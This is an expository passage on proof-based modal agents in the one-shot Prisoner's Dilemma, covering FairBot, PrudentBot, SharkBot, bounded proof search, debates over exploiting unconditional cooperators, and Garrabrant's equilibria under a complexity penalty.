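The result covers every rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, however deeply the agent's formula nests its boxes. The word "provably" doesn't exclude any of them, because if X cooperated with FairBot but PA couldn't prove it, FairBot would find no proof and would defect.

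Mentioning a third program is necessary but not sufficient. JustBot, another program from the same paper, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates with X under the same condition, so JustBot makes the same moves and gets only 2 against CooperateBot. JustBot is also less safe than FairBot, since a program that recognises FairBot's text can cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot.

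### PrudentBot needs a second level of proof

Like the simplified PrudentBot, no other agent of depth 1 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, even by testing its opponent against CooperateBot or FairBot instead. Suppose that X has depth 1 and does both.

1. PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, since otherwise FairBot would defect.
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against CooperateBot. CooperateBot makes the same move against everyone, so each of X's provability conditions reduces to either □⊤ or □⊥. PA+1 proves that □⊤ is true and □⊥ is false, which is enough to work out X's move.
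3. Now imagine that PA proves its own inconsistency, which is the statement □□⊥. An inconsistent PA would make FairBot cooperate with everyone. PA would therefore prove that FairBot cooperates with everyone, exactly as CooperateBot does.
4. X has only one layer of boxes, so its move depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's moves. In the imagined case PA proves the same things about FairBot and CooperateBot, so X treats them alike.
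5. By lines 1 and 2, PA+1 proves that X does not treat them alike. It therefore proves that the imagined case is false: PA does not prove its own inconsistency.
6. This is another way of stating that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

PrudentBot avoids the contradiction at line 2. It defects against CooperateBot, but PA+1 can't prove this, because the proof would have to show that PA+1 has no false proof about CooperateBot. The proof needs PA+2, which is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

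A modal agent that exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot must refer to at least one third program and use at least one more level of proof than FairBot does. PrudentBot uses exactly this minimum, with rank 1 and depth 2.

Programs that aren't modal agents can exploit CooperateBot more simply. CliqueBot does so with a simple text comparison, but it also defects against FairBot. A designer could instead add a line to FairBot that makes it defect if the opponent's text is CooperateBot's. This check matches only that exact text, so adding a comment to CooperateBot's code defeats it.

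### Proof limits make prudence harder

A runnable PrudentBot must limit its search, so it considers only proofs of length at most k. Two bounded FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough, but bounding PrudentBot causes a problem because it must also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

A bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot because it searches all proofs of length up to k and finds none showing that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must prove that this search fails. The unbounded PrudentBot does so by moving to the stronger system PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a bounded program has no stronger system to move to and can only raise its limit on proof length.

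Such a certificate exists for any particular k because the search is finite. A proof in PA can list every text of up to k characters and check that none of them is the proof in question. But this list is far longer than k characters, and PrudentBot can use the certificate only if some version fits within its own budget.

No general rule guarantees a short certificate that a proof search fails. To show this, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of length at most k that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so a sound system has no such proof. The search fails and AntiBot defects, so "AntiBot defects against its copy" is true but has no proof of length k or less. If every failed search of budget k had a certificate of length k, this statement would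 have one too.

PrudentBot doesn't need certificates for every failed search, only for those of its likely partners. Whether these fit depends on how long a proof PA needs to show that no proof of length up to n ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák established that its length must be at least n raised to some small positive power. Whether about n symbols are enough is an open question, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. (Their proof system is PA with two extra symbols for the players' actions.)

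They worked out a bounded PrudentBot's moves against fourteen programs, including its own copy, when all the programs have the same large budget:

| | If the certificates fit | If they don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Against a copy | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Against FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Against CIMCIC | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Against CooperateBot | PrudentBot exploits it | PrudentBot exploits it |

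If the certificates don't fit, the bounded PrudentBot defects against all fourteen. Two designers who submitted it would get 1 each, the same as if they had both submitted DefectBot.

One workaround is to give the DefectBot test a much larger budget than the searches whose failure it has to certify. Without a shortcut, that budget has to cover an exhaustive check, and with an alphabet of 100 characters there are 10^2000 texts of length 1,000. The designer would also have to guess the size of other designers' budgets. A PrudentBot that can certify the failure of searches up to 1,000 characters may still reject a FairBot that searches up to a million.

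The open problem affects some of FairBot's matches too, but it can't make FairBot lose 2 points to a cheat. For example, a program might search for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defect if it finds one and otherwise cooperate. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBot cooperates and gets 2 if the failure has a short enough certificate, and otherwise defects and gets 3.

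### Partners that PrudentBot loses

Even with unlimited proofs, PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against some opponents. The table gives the payoffs for five programs, with CooperateBot for comparison.

| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| Double-box program | 2 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 1 + 2ε |
| Simulated tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 |
| WaitFairBot | 1 | 1 |

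As transhumanist atom understander noted, the double-box program fails the DefectBot test because PA+1 can't prove that it defects. A test that used PA+2 would be strong enough. Barasz and colleagues observe that PrudentBot can use a much stronger system for this test without becoming exploitable, and that it would then cooperate with more programs. But each step up handles only one more box, so some program always fails. The program with three boxes fails with PA+2, and the one with four fails with PA+3.

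The ε-grounded FairBot accidentally cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The original PrudentBot requires certain defection against DefectBot, so it rejects this FairBot for any ε above zero. If ε is small, both programs then average about 1, when they could have had 2. Oesterheld fixed this by giving PrudentBot a threshold θ. The opponent passes if PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate as long as θ is no more than 1 − ε. A threshold of 0.95 admits a partner with ε at 1% and rejects one with ε at 10%. Designers who can't talk to each other therefore also have to choose compatible values of θ and ε.

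Simulated tit-for-tat adapts the repeated-game strategy to one-shot games. It runs its opponent's code against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so tit-for-tat cooperates with FairBot and both get 2. But PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so tit-for-tat defects against it and both get 1. Duclaux and colleagues found the same result for the bounded versions, however the bounded consistency problem is resolved.

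Changing the DefectBot test would not help here, because simulated tit-for-tat passes it. It defects against DefectBot because DefectBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot misses out on mutual cooperation with simulated tit-for-tat because PrudentBot itself defects against CooperateBot. Any unexploitable program that defects against CooperateBot has the same problem with a whole series of opponents. Let level 1 be simulated tit-for-tat, let level 2 copy what its opponent does against level 1, and so on. Level 1 defects against any program that defects against CooperateBot. An unexploitable program then defects against level 1 in return, so level 2 defects against it too, and the same happens at every higher level. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and with the programs at every level.

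Simulated tit-for-tat is not itself a safe design. A program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everyone else gets 3 from it.

FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against WaitFairBot. There is one WaitFairBot for each number K, and it cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PA can't prove the consistency of PA+K, so it never proves that a WaitFairBot cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot both need such a proof to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues state more generally that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. This limit applies to conditional cooperators in general, and prudence does not make it worse.

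PrudentBot scores 1 point less than FairBot against each double-box program or simulated tit-for-tat, and 1 point more against each CooperateBot. Against a mixture of these programs and others that treat FairBot and PrudentBot alike, PrudentBot therefore outscores FairBot only if CooperateBots outnumber the double-box programs and simulated tit-for-tats combined.

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against some other opponents. One example is a program that cooperates when PA+2 proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. It defects against FairBot, which gets 1, and cooperates with PrudentBot. It also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. Such examples are unavoidable, because Barasz and colleagues proved that whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and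 defects against the second. They still thought PrudentBot good enough in practice, because they expected unconditional programs and ordinary conditional cooperators to be common and specially designed punishers to be rare. The theorems don't settle whether people will write programs in those proportions.

### SharkBot

To some readers the choice of DefectBot as the test case seemed arbitrary. If a player is considering defection, what matters is whether the opponent would still cooperate knowing that the player defects. In 2026 a commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed SharkBot, which tests this without mentioning a third program. It starts from Payor's version of FairBot and adds an exception: it defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates even though SharkBot provably defects. With P for "SharkBot cooperates" and Q for "the opponent cooperates",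 the rule is

> P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ ¬□(□¬P ∧ Q)

Against CooperateBot, Q is always true, so the rule reduces to P ↔ ¬□□¬P. SharkBot therefore defects exactly when it is provable that its defection is provable. By Löb's theorem, it does defect, and it gets a payoff of 3.

The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot would also cooperate with FairBot and with itself. The theorem about rank rules this out for FairBot. SharkBot's rule refers only to the two players' moves in the current match, and Barasz and colleagues proved that letting a modal agent refer to its own move doesn't raise its rank. SharkBot therefore has rank 0, and since it defects against CooperateBot, it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

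SharkBot loses this match, getting 0 while FairBot gets 3. FairBot's rule is Q ↔ □P. Substituting this into SharkBot's rule makes the first condition trivial and turns the second into ¬□□⊥, the statement that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. This statement is true, so SharkBot cooperates. But PA can't prove it, so FairBot finds no proof that SharkBot cooperates, and FairBot defects.

Two SharkBots defect against each other. Their moves are the same, so the first condition becomes □(□P → P), where P means that SharkBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, this holds only if PA proves P. PA never proves P, because SharkBot cooperates only if something is unprovable, and a proof that anything is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent.

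Others in the discussion suspected that unlimited proof search was the wrong setting for the idea and suggested searches with different length limits. One supporter argued that SharkBot would then fail more gracefully than a PrudentBot, because it would cooperate if it ran out of time while checking whether it could get away with defecting, whereas a PrudentBot that runs out of time defects. But a bounded FairBot would still have to prove that SharkBot's check had failed before it could cooperate, so the job of certifying a failed search would shift from SharkBot to its partner.

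## Arguments over whether exploiting unconditional cooperators is desirable

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, while PrudentBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues write that FairBot "wastes utility" here, but others count this leniency in its favour. They disagree partly because they judge programs by different standards, such as how much a program earns for its designer, how much the two designers earn between them, or which programs become common once it is around.

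### Own payoff, total payoff and spread

Each cell below gives the submitting designer's share of the match's total payoff, so "3 of 3" means the opponent gets nothing.

| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| FairBot | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| PrudentBot | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

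PrudentBot's own payoff is at least as high as the others' in every column. FairBot produces a higher total payoff, however, because when PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, PrudentBot's designer gains 1 point and CooperateBot's designer loses 2.

But CooperateBot does even better by total payoff. CooperateBot and DefectBot together produce 3, whereas FairBot and DefectBot produce only 2. Someone who wanted the largest total in every match would therefore let others cheat them. The obvious objection is that this makes cheating profitable and encourages more of it. Because that objection concerns how cheating spreads rather than the total in a match, FairBot's defenders can't rest their case on the total alone.

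The total also depends on the payoff scale. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, exploiting a cooperator would raise the total from 4 to 5. Exploitation cannot raise the total if the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of the exploiter's and victim's payoffs, a condition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Some theorists include this condition in the definition of the game.

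The condition holds for ordinary exchange. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each decides whether to give their cap away. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If Rose gives Bill her cap and he keeps his, he saves a cap worth 1 to him and denies her one worth 2 to her. Adding these numbers assumes that a point means the same to both people. The dilemma doesn't depend on that assumption, since each player compares only their own payoffs.

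A table of single matches doesn't show how a program affects which types spread, because that depends on which other programs are in the population and how quickly each type grows.

### Bad play, rocks and cold viruses

The argument for exploiting unconditional cooperators starts from the player's own payoff. In *Modeling Rational Players*, the economist Ken Binmore (1987) objected to theories in which a rational player can cope only with opponents who reason the same way. He compared such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had also played correctly. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Barasz and colleagues, that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

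FairBot resembles the bridge expert in that it treats CooperateBot as if it were another FairBot. The comparison is less apt in terms of payoffs, because bridge is zero-sum. Exploiting a mistake in bridge leaves the total payoff unchanged, whereas exploiting CooperateBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers it. Binmore also went further than PrudentBot's design does, because he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Barasz and colleagues adopt his demand but not this conclusion.

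The paper argues that people sympathise with CooperateBot because they imagine a person. In its deliberately silly example, you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. You would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make you so ill that you go to hospital, where there is a small chance that it causes an outbreak. You know that cold viruses almost never do this. Formally, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, and cooperating would mean going out and infecting your friends to repay the virus for its restraint, which nobody feels obliged to do.

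The world has no built-in division between agents and everything else. Anything that doesn't predict your actions behaves like a CooperateBot or a DefectBot in some suitably described game. Barasz and colleagues, announcing the paper on LessWrong, warned against writing a program that makes concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

The virus example works because no one cares about the virus's welfare, and the virus's payoffs have to be invented. According to a footnote in the paper, making the host sicker usually gives a virus fewer chances to spread, so a real cold virus gives up nothing by staying mild. A designer who submits CooperateBot, however, does give up a point, and receives 0 when PrudentBot defects. The argument for exploitation is strong if the program game is a model of decision-making in general, where most things that "cooperate" are inanimate, like rocks, but much weaker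 if the game is about software that people send to act for them.

### Caring about the other designer

Barasz and colleagues accept that concern for the other party matters. They write that if you cared about viruses roughly as much as you do about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that this consideration applies far more to humans than to viruses.

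Whether a designer should exploit CooperateBot depends on how much they care about the other designer's points. Suppose they value each of those points at w points of their own. Against CooperateBot, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against DefectBot, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. The designer should therefore cooperate with both programs if w is more than ½ and defect against both if w is less than ½.

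FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, so equal concern for everybody can't justify its behaviour in these two matches. Caring more about trusting people than about cheats could justify it. If w is 0.8 for CooperateBot's designer and 0.2 for DefectBot's, FairBot makes the better move in both matches. A designer could also defect against DefectBot to discourage cheating, but that reason is again about spread.

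If the payoffs include everything a designer cares about, then exploiting CooperateBot is by definition the right choice for that designer. But 3, 2, 1 and 0 may not be the true payoffs in a given case. Someone who writes PrudentBot with only money in mind may find that it cheats people they would have dealt with fairly in person.

A modal agent responds only to how its opponent behaves, so neither FairBot nor PrudentBot can distinguish a rock from a trusting person if the two behave identically. FairBot cooperates with both, while PrudentBot exploits both.

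### Programs that punish exploiters

Exploitation may also not be beneficial if other programs punish it. The best-known example is TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1, although it could have got 2 if it provably cooperated with DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. The reply is convincing for TrollBot, because TrollBot defects against copies of itself, so two designers who submit it get 1 each, and against CooperateBot it gets 2 where DefectBot gets 3. TrollBot isn't much of an argument for FairBot either, since FairBot also defects against DefectBot and so also gets 1 against TrollBot.

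A commenter on LessWrong proposed a more relevant punisher called MamaBear, which cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear, a program whose behavior is left unspecified. If BabyBear is a CooperateBot, MamaBear is simulated tit-for-tat, which cooperates with FairBot but not with PrudentBot. Whether exploitation is advantageous then depends on the ratio of MamaBears to BabyBears, which the commenter called an empirical question.

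The announcement's author expected CooperateBots to be more common because he thought of them as occurring naturally. That is plausible if inanimate objects such as rocks count as CooperateBots. But when the trusting party is a person, people do set up protectors on purpose. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) describes one such case. In the late 18th century, Jeremy Bentham argued that usurers, who lend at extortionate rates, benefit society by shaking people out of their sluggishness and teaching them to look after themselves. His argument was influential in Germany, where the criminal code of 1871 at first contained no punishment for usury, though legislators soon added one.

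### "If I defected, would you?"

In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson proposed reciprocal cooperation, a rule for exploiting only unconditional cooperators. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, you cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did and defect if you didn't, and otherwise you defect. CooperateBot would cooperate even if you defected, so a reciprocal cooperator defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

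The obvious way to turn this into a proof-based program is to have it cooperate if it can prove that its opponent cooperates if and only if it does. With P for "this program cooperates" and Q for "the opponent cooperates", the rule is

> P ↔ □(P ↔ Q)

Surprisingly, this program cooperates with CooperateBot:

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so Q is true and PA can prove it. The statement P ↔ Q is then equivalent to P.
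2. The rule therefore becomes P ↔ □P. In particular, PA proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the program cooperates.

The problem is that the program's rule uses a material conditional, in which "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Because the program cooperates, "if I defect, CooperateBot defects" has a false first half and counts as true. Danielson's rule uses a counterfactual conditional, which is about what would happen if the program defected. "If I defected, CooperateBot would defect" is plainly false. CIMCIC, which checks only whether its cooperation implies its opponent's, also uses a material conditional and also cooperates with CooperateBot. Adding the other direction doesn't help. A reply in the LessWrong discussion showed that the two-way rule is FairBot again.

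Counterfactuals about programs are hard to define. Whether a program cooperates with a particular opponent is a fact of arithmetic, so supposing that a cooperating program defects is like supposing that 7 is even. PA can derive anything from a supposition that it can refute. Participants in the discussion disagreed over whether anyone had a good theory of such suppositions. PrudentBot doesn't need one because it instead checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, a program that actually defects. This check can give a different answer from the counterfactual, since an opponent may treat DefectBot differently from a PrudentBot that defects.

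Another commenter proposed keeping the material "if" and adding an exception. This program cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's, and cannot prove that its defection does so too:

> P ↔ □(P → Q) ∧ ¬□(¬P → Q)

The program gets 3 points from CooperateBot and cooperates with a copy of itself. But it has rank 0, so, like SharkBot, it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot, and it and FairBot defect against each other. Compared with mutual cooperation, it gains a point against CooperateBot and loses one against FairBot. Its proposer blamed FairBot, arguing that if FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everybody and the right response would be to defect. On this argument, FairBot defects because the program would make the right choice in a case that never arises. The announcement's author found this interesting, but still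 thought that a good decision theory ought to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot.

### Moral monsters, rabbits and foxes

Danielson proposed his rule in response to the philosopher David Gauthier, who had tried to show that morality and self-interest coincide. Gauthier's conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return, including people who would have cooperated regardless. Philipps illustrates the difference between the two rules with two merchants. Gauthier's merchant always sells at the fair price, while Danielson's does so only if the customer bargains.

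Danielson asked what reason a self-interested player has to spare unconditional cooperators. Gauthier replied that a player who exploits them is a "moral monster". Danielson defended the exploiter on moral grounds, though he could have answered that he was talking only about rationality. He argued that conditional cooperators who support unconditional ones indirectly support the cheats who prey on them. Reciprocal cooperators push out both the unconditional cooperators and the cheats. Philipps compares this to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes starve.

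Philipps rejects the argument when it is applied to real people instead of rabbits. He writes that it would then recommend eliminating the careless so that profiteers lose their income, or getting rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. A state that followed such reasoning would have given up being a moral entity. He still takes Danielson's work seriously, because people use arguments of this form in law and politics.

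His objection is decisive if eliminating a type means harming the people who belong to it. Among programs, a type can also disappear because designers stop submitting it. A designer whose CooperateBot scores 0 against a PrudentBot can submit a FairBot next time, which is the kind of lesson Bentham thought usurers teach. The harm is then limited to the points lost before the switch, although designers who can't rewrite their programs, or never find out why they are losing, keep losing points.

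Danielson's defence also requires that exploiters keep cheats out. Each match in which PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot lowers the total payoff by 1, and each match that changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises it by 2. Exploitation therefore raises the total only if it brings about more than one such change for every two CooperateBots exploited.

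## Equilibrium analysis when complexity has a price

Danielson's defence of exploiters depends on the claim that they keep cheats out. When programs cost nothing, FairBots mostly keep cheats out on their own, since they earn more than DefectBots in any mixture of the two. The population is still vulnerable because CooperateBots can drift in. PrudentBots stop this drift. If they make up a share p of the population, CooperateBots average 2 − 2p, while FairBots and PrudentBots still get at least 2. Once the CooperateBots are gone, though, PrudentBots and FairBots earn the same, so the PrudentBots can drift away and the CooperateBots can return.

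A penalty on complexity breaks these ties. CooperateBot runs no proof search, so among FairBots it gets a higher payoff than they do and spreads by selection instead of by chance. FairBot is in turn penalized less than PrudentBot. If each designer has to choose a single program, the result is a slide into defection.

### Garrabrant's game

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, writing on LessWrong, analysed a version of the game in which each designer pays a small amount e for every level of modal depth. CooperateBot and DefectBot are free, FairBot costs e and PrudentBot costs 2e. The price changes what designers earn but not how the programs play, since, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, programs of this kind make no reference to payoffs. Each cell gives the row program's payoff after the price:

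| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 − e | 1 − e | 2 − e | 2 − e |
| PrudentBot | 3 − 2e | 1 − 2e | 2 − 2e | 2 − 2e |

The best reply to each opponent is the program with the largest entry in that opponent's column. Against PrudentBot it is FairBot, which achieves mutual cooperation just as a second PrudentBot would, but is one level simpler. Against FairBot it is CooperateBot, which gets 2 with no complexity penalty. Against both CooperateBot and DefectBot it is DefectBot.

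In a pure equilibrium, each designer picks one program for certain, and each program is a best reply to the other. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, the best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to either CooperateBot or DefectBot is DefectBot. Two DefectBots are therefore the only pure equilibrium among the four programs. Two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. With e at 0.1, they get 1.9 each, and either designer could get 2 by submitting CooperateBot instead.

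Garrabrant believed that mutual DefectBot is the only pure equilibrium among all modal agents, but he did not prove it. The case where at least one program in an equilibrium pair defects is easy to prove. The other program's designer gets at most 1, minus the complexity penalty, while DefectBot would guarantee them at least 1 with no penalty. So they must be submitting DefectBot, and the best reply to that is DefectBot.

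Pairs of programs that cooperate with each other are harder to rule out as equilibria. Garrabrant hoped to do so by showing that any program of depth n that cooperates with another program of depth n also cooperates with some program of depth n − 1. The partner's designer could then save e by submitting the shallower program. FairBot and PrudentBot fit this pattern, because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.

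The lemma is false as a general claim, however. Consider a program of depth 1 that cooperates if PA proves neither that its opponent cooperates nor that its opponent defects. It cooperates with the program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent, which also has depth 1, because PA can't settle what that program does. But it defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, the only programs of depth 0, because PA easily proves what they do. This example doesn't refute the conjecture, because the pair isn't an equilibrium. The partner in fact cooperates with everyone, so DefectBot would get 3 against it. But the proof would need a different lemma, perhaps one restricted to programs that can't be exploited.

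### How many CooperateBots it takes

The chain of best replies doesn't show how common CooperateBots must be before DefectBot does better than they do. Suppose that e is 0.1 and that a population of FairBots contains a share c of CooperateBots. FairBot gets 1.9 and CooperateBot gets 2, whatever c is. A rare DefectBot gets 1 + 2c, so it does better than CooperateBot only when c is above 0.5. A rare PrudentBot gets 1.8 + c.

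| Share of CooperateBots | FairBot | CooperateBot | Rare DefectBot | Rare PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 45% | 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot when CooperateBots make up more than 10% of the population, and DefectBot does so only when CooperateBots make up more than 45%. To spread, a newcomer has to beat the average of the whole population, which includes the CooperateBots' score of 2, so the thresholds for spreading are slightly higher, at about 11% and 47%.

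So as CooperateBots multiply, PrudentBot becomes profitable long before DefectBot does. PrudentBots then reduce what CooperateBots earn, which can keep CooperateBots from reaching 45%. For a general price e, PrudentBot overtakes FairBot at c = e, and DefectBot overtakes FairBot at c = (1 − e)/2. PrudentBot's threshold is lower when e < 1/3.

This analysis assumes that someone is ready to submit PrudentBot. If designers had thought of only the three simpler programs, nothing would stop CooperateBots from spreading until DefectBots arrived.

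### The mixed equilibrium

In a mixed equilibrium, designers choose among several programs with fixed probabilities. These probabilities can also describe each program's share of a population. All the programs in the mix must earn the same, because designers would otherwise drop the ones that earn less. Garrabrant found a mix of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot that meets this condition. Let their shares be c, f and p.

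1. CooperateBot gets 2 from everyone except the PrudentBots, which leave it with 0. It averages 2 − 2p.
2. FairBot gets 2 from everyone and pays e. It earns 2 − e, so it matches CooperateBot when p = e/2.
3. PrudentBot gets 2 from everyone, plus an extra point from each CooperateBot, and pays 2e. It averages 2 + c − 2e, which matches FairBot when c = e.
4. FairBots make up the rest, so f = 1 − 3e/2.

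With e at 0.1, the mix is 5% PrudentBot, 10% CooperateBot and 85% FairBot, and each program earns 1.9. DefectBot would earn 1.2. Each program earns what it would in a population of FairBots alone, but now no designer can gain by switching to CooperateBot.

Garrabrant first assumed that mutual defection would be the only equilibrium, then suspected that there was another but thought it might require infinitely many different programs. CooperateBots avoid the complexity penalty for punishing defectors by leaving that to others, and FairBots do the same with punishing CooperateBots. It seems that another program would then have to punish FairBots, and so on. The series stops at PrudentBot because its gains from exploiting CooperateBots exactly offset the penalty for its extra complexity.

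Exploitation is rare in this equilibrium. A CooperateBot meets a PrudentBot in a fraction e² of matches, or 1% when e is 0.1, and every other match ends in mutual cooperation. The average payoff is 0.1 below 2, and complexity accounts for 0.095 of that gap and exploitation for 0.005.

Removing PrudentBot from the options tests Danielson's claim that exploiters are good for everyone else. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot then have a mixed equilibrium with shares of ½ − e, e and ½. At e = 0.1, that is 40% CooperateBot, 10% DefectBot and 50% FairBot, all earning 1.8. A DefectBot exploits a CooperateBot in 8% of matches, and another 11% end in mutual defection. A PrudentBot entering this mix would earn 2.1. The equilibrium with PrudentBots has no DefectBots, less exploitation and a higher average payoff. It also has far fewer CooperateBots, though those that remain earn 1.9 instead of 1.8.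 Comparing the equilibria supports Danielson's claim, but it doesn't show that a population would move from one to the other.

A check must also save its user enough to cover its price. CooperateBot loses 2 points whenever it meets a PrudentBot, and PrudentBots have a share of e/2, so without FairBot's check it loses e points on average, which equals the price of the check. The same balance appears in another game, where only one player can inspect the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver, Alice, who might let a company's AI manage $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses the $100,000. For $7,000 she can simulate the AI beforehand to find out what it will do.

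In the cooperative equilibrium, the company defects 7% of the time, so trusting it blindly costs Alice an average of $7,000, the same as simulating it. She simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. Kovařík and colleagues found that, over a wide range of prices, a cheaper simulation makes the company defect less but doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Likewise, halving e in Garrabrant's game halves the share of PrudentBots. Both games also have a bad equilibrium. In the first, Alice walks away because she expects to lose her money, and in Garrabrant's, both designers submit DefectBot.

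### Why no other modal agent does better

Garrabrant showed that his mix remains an equilibrium when designers can submit any modal agent. The argument proceeds by depth. The figures here are for e = 0.1.

- **Depth 0:** The only programs are CooperateBot, which earns 1.9 like everyone else in the mix, and DefectBot, which earns 1.2.
- **Depth 2 or more:** PrudentBot already gets the most that any program can get from each of the three, which is 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from the other two. A deeper program can't get more and costs at least as much.
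- **Depth 1:** The program pays the same as FairBot, so to earn more it has to exploit CooperateBot and still achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. No program of depth 1 can do both. If it exploits CooperateBot and gives up on FairBot, it averages at most 1.15.

The equilibrium therefore depends on the logical fact that no program of depth 1 can play as PrudentBot does. If one could, it would earn 2 against this mix and displace the others.

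The penalty for complexity also has to be deducted from payoffs. If designers instead use simplicity only to break ties between programs that earn exactly the same, no set of shares could make them indifferent among the three programs in Garrabrant's mix, because those programs have different depths. For repeated play with this kind of tie-breaking, Volij (2000) found in *In Defense Of Defect* that the machine that always defects is the only evolutionarily stable one. Garrabrant's mix isn't evolutionarily stable either, since populations in his simulations circled around it instead of settling.

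### Other prices

PrudentBot need not cost exactly twice as much as FairBot. Let F be the price of FairBot and P the price of PrudentBot, both measured relative to CooperateBot and DefectBot. The same calculation gives:

- PrudentBot's share is F/2.
- CooperateBot's share is P − F.
- FairBot has the remaining 1 − P + F/2.
- Everyone earns 2 − F.

The share of exploiters thus depends only on FairBot's complexity penalty, and the share of unconditional cooperators depends only on PrudentBot's extra penalty. If FairBot's penalty rises, CooperateBot gains a payoff advantage, and it takes more PrudentBots to cancel it. If PrudentBot's extra penalty rises, there must be more CooperateBots for it to exploit to make up the difference.

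DefectBot would earn 1 + 2(P − F) against this mix. It stays out as long as P is at most (1 + F)/2.

| FairBot's price | PrudentBot's price | PrudentBots | CooperateBots | FairBots | Everyone earns | DefectBot would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 1% | 98.5% | 1.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% | 10% | 85% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 15% | 10% | 75% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 55% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
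| 0.1 | 0.6 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The last row is not an equilibrium, because DefectBot would earn more than any program in the mix. At these prices, PrudentBots need so many CooperateBots to exploit that DefectBots can profit from exploiting them too.

If PrudentBot's complexity penalty were no larger than FairBot's, CooperateBot would not appear in equilibrium. Two PrudentBots would then be a pure equilibrium among the four programs, provided that PrudentBot's penalty was below 1. Penalising complexity therefore doesn't always favour naive designs. A large difference between the penalties of the two conditional cooperators is what helps CooperateBot.

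These formulas cover only the four programs. The argument that no other modal agent does better relied on a price per level of depth, and if complexity were priced differently, some other program might do better.

### Equilibria with less cooperation

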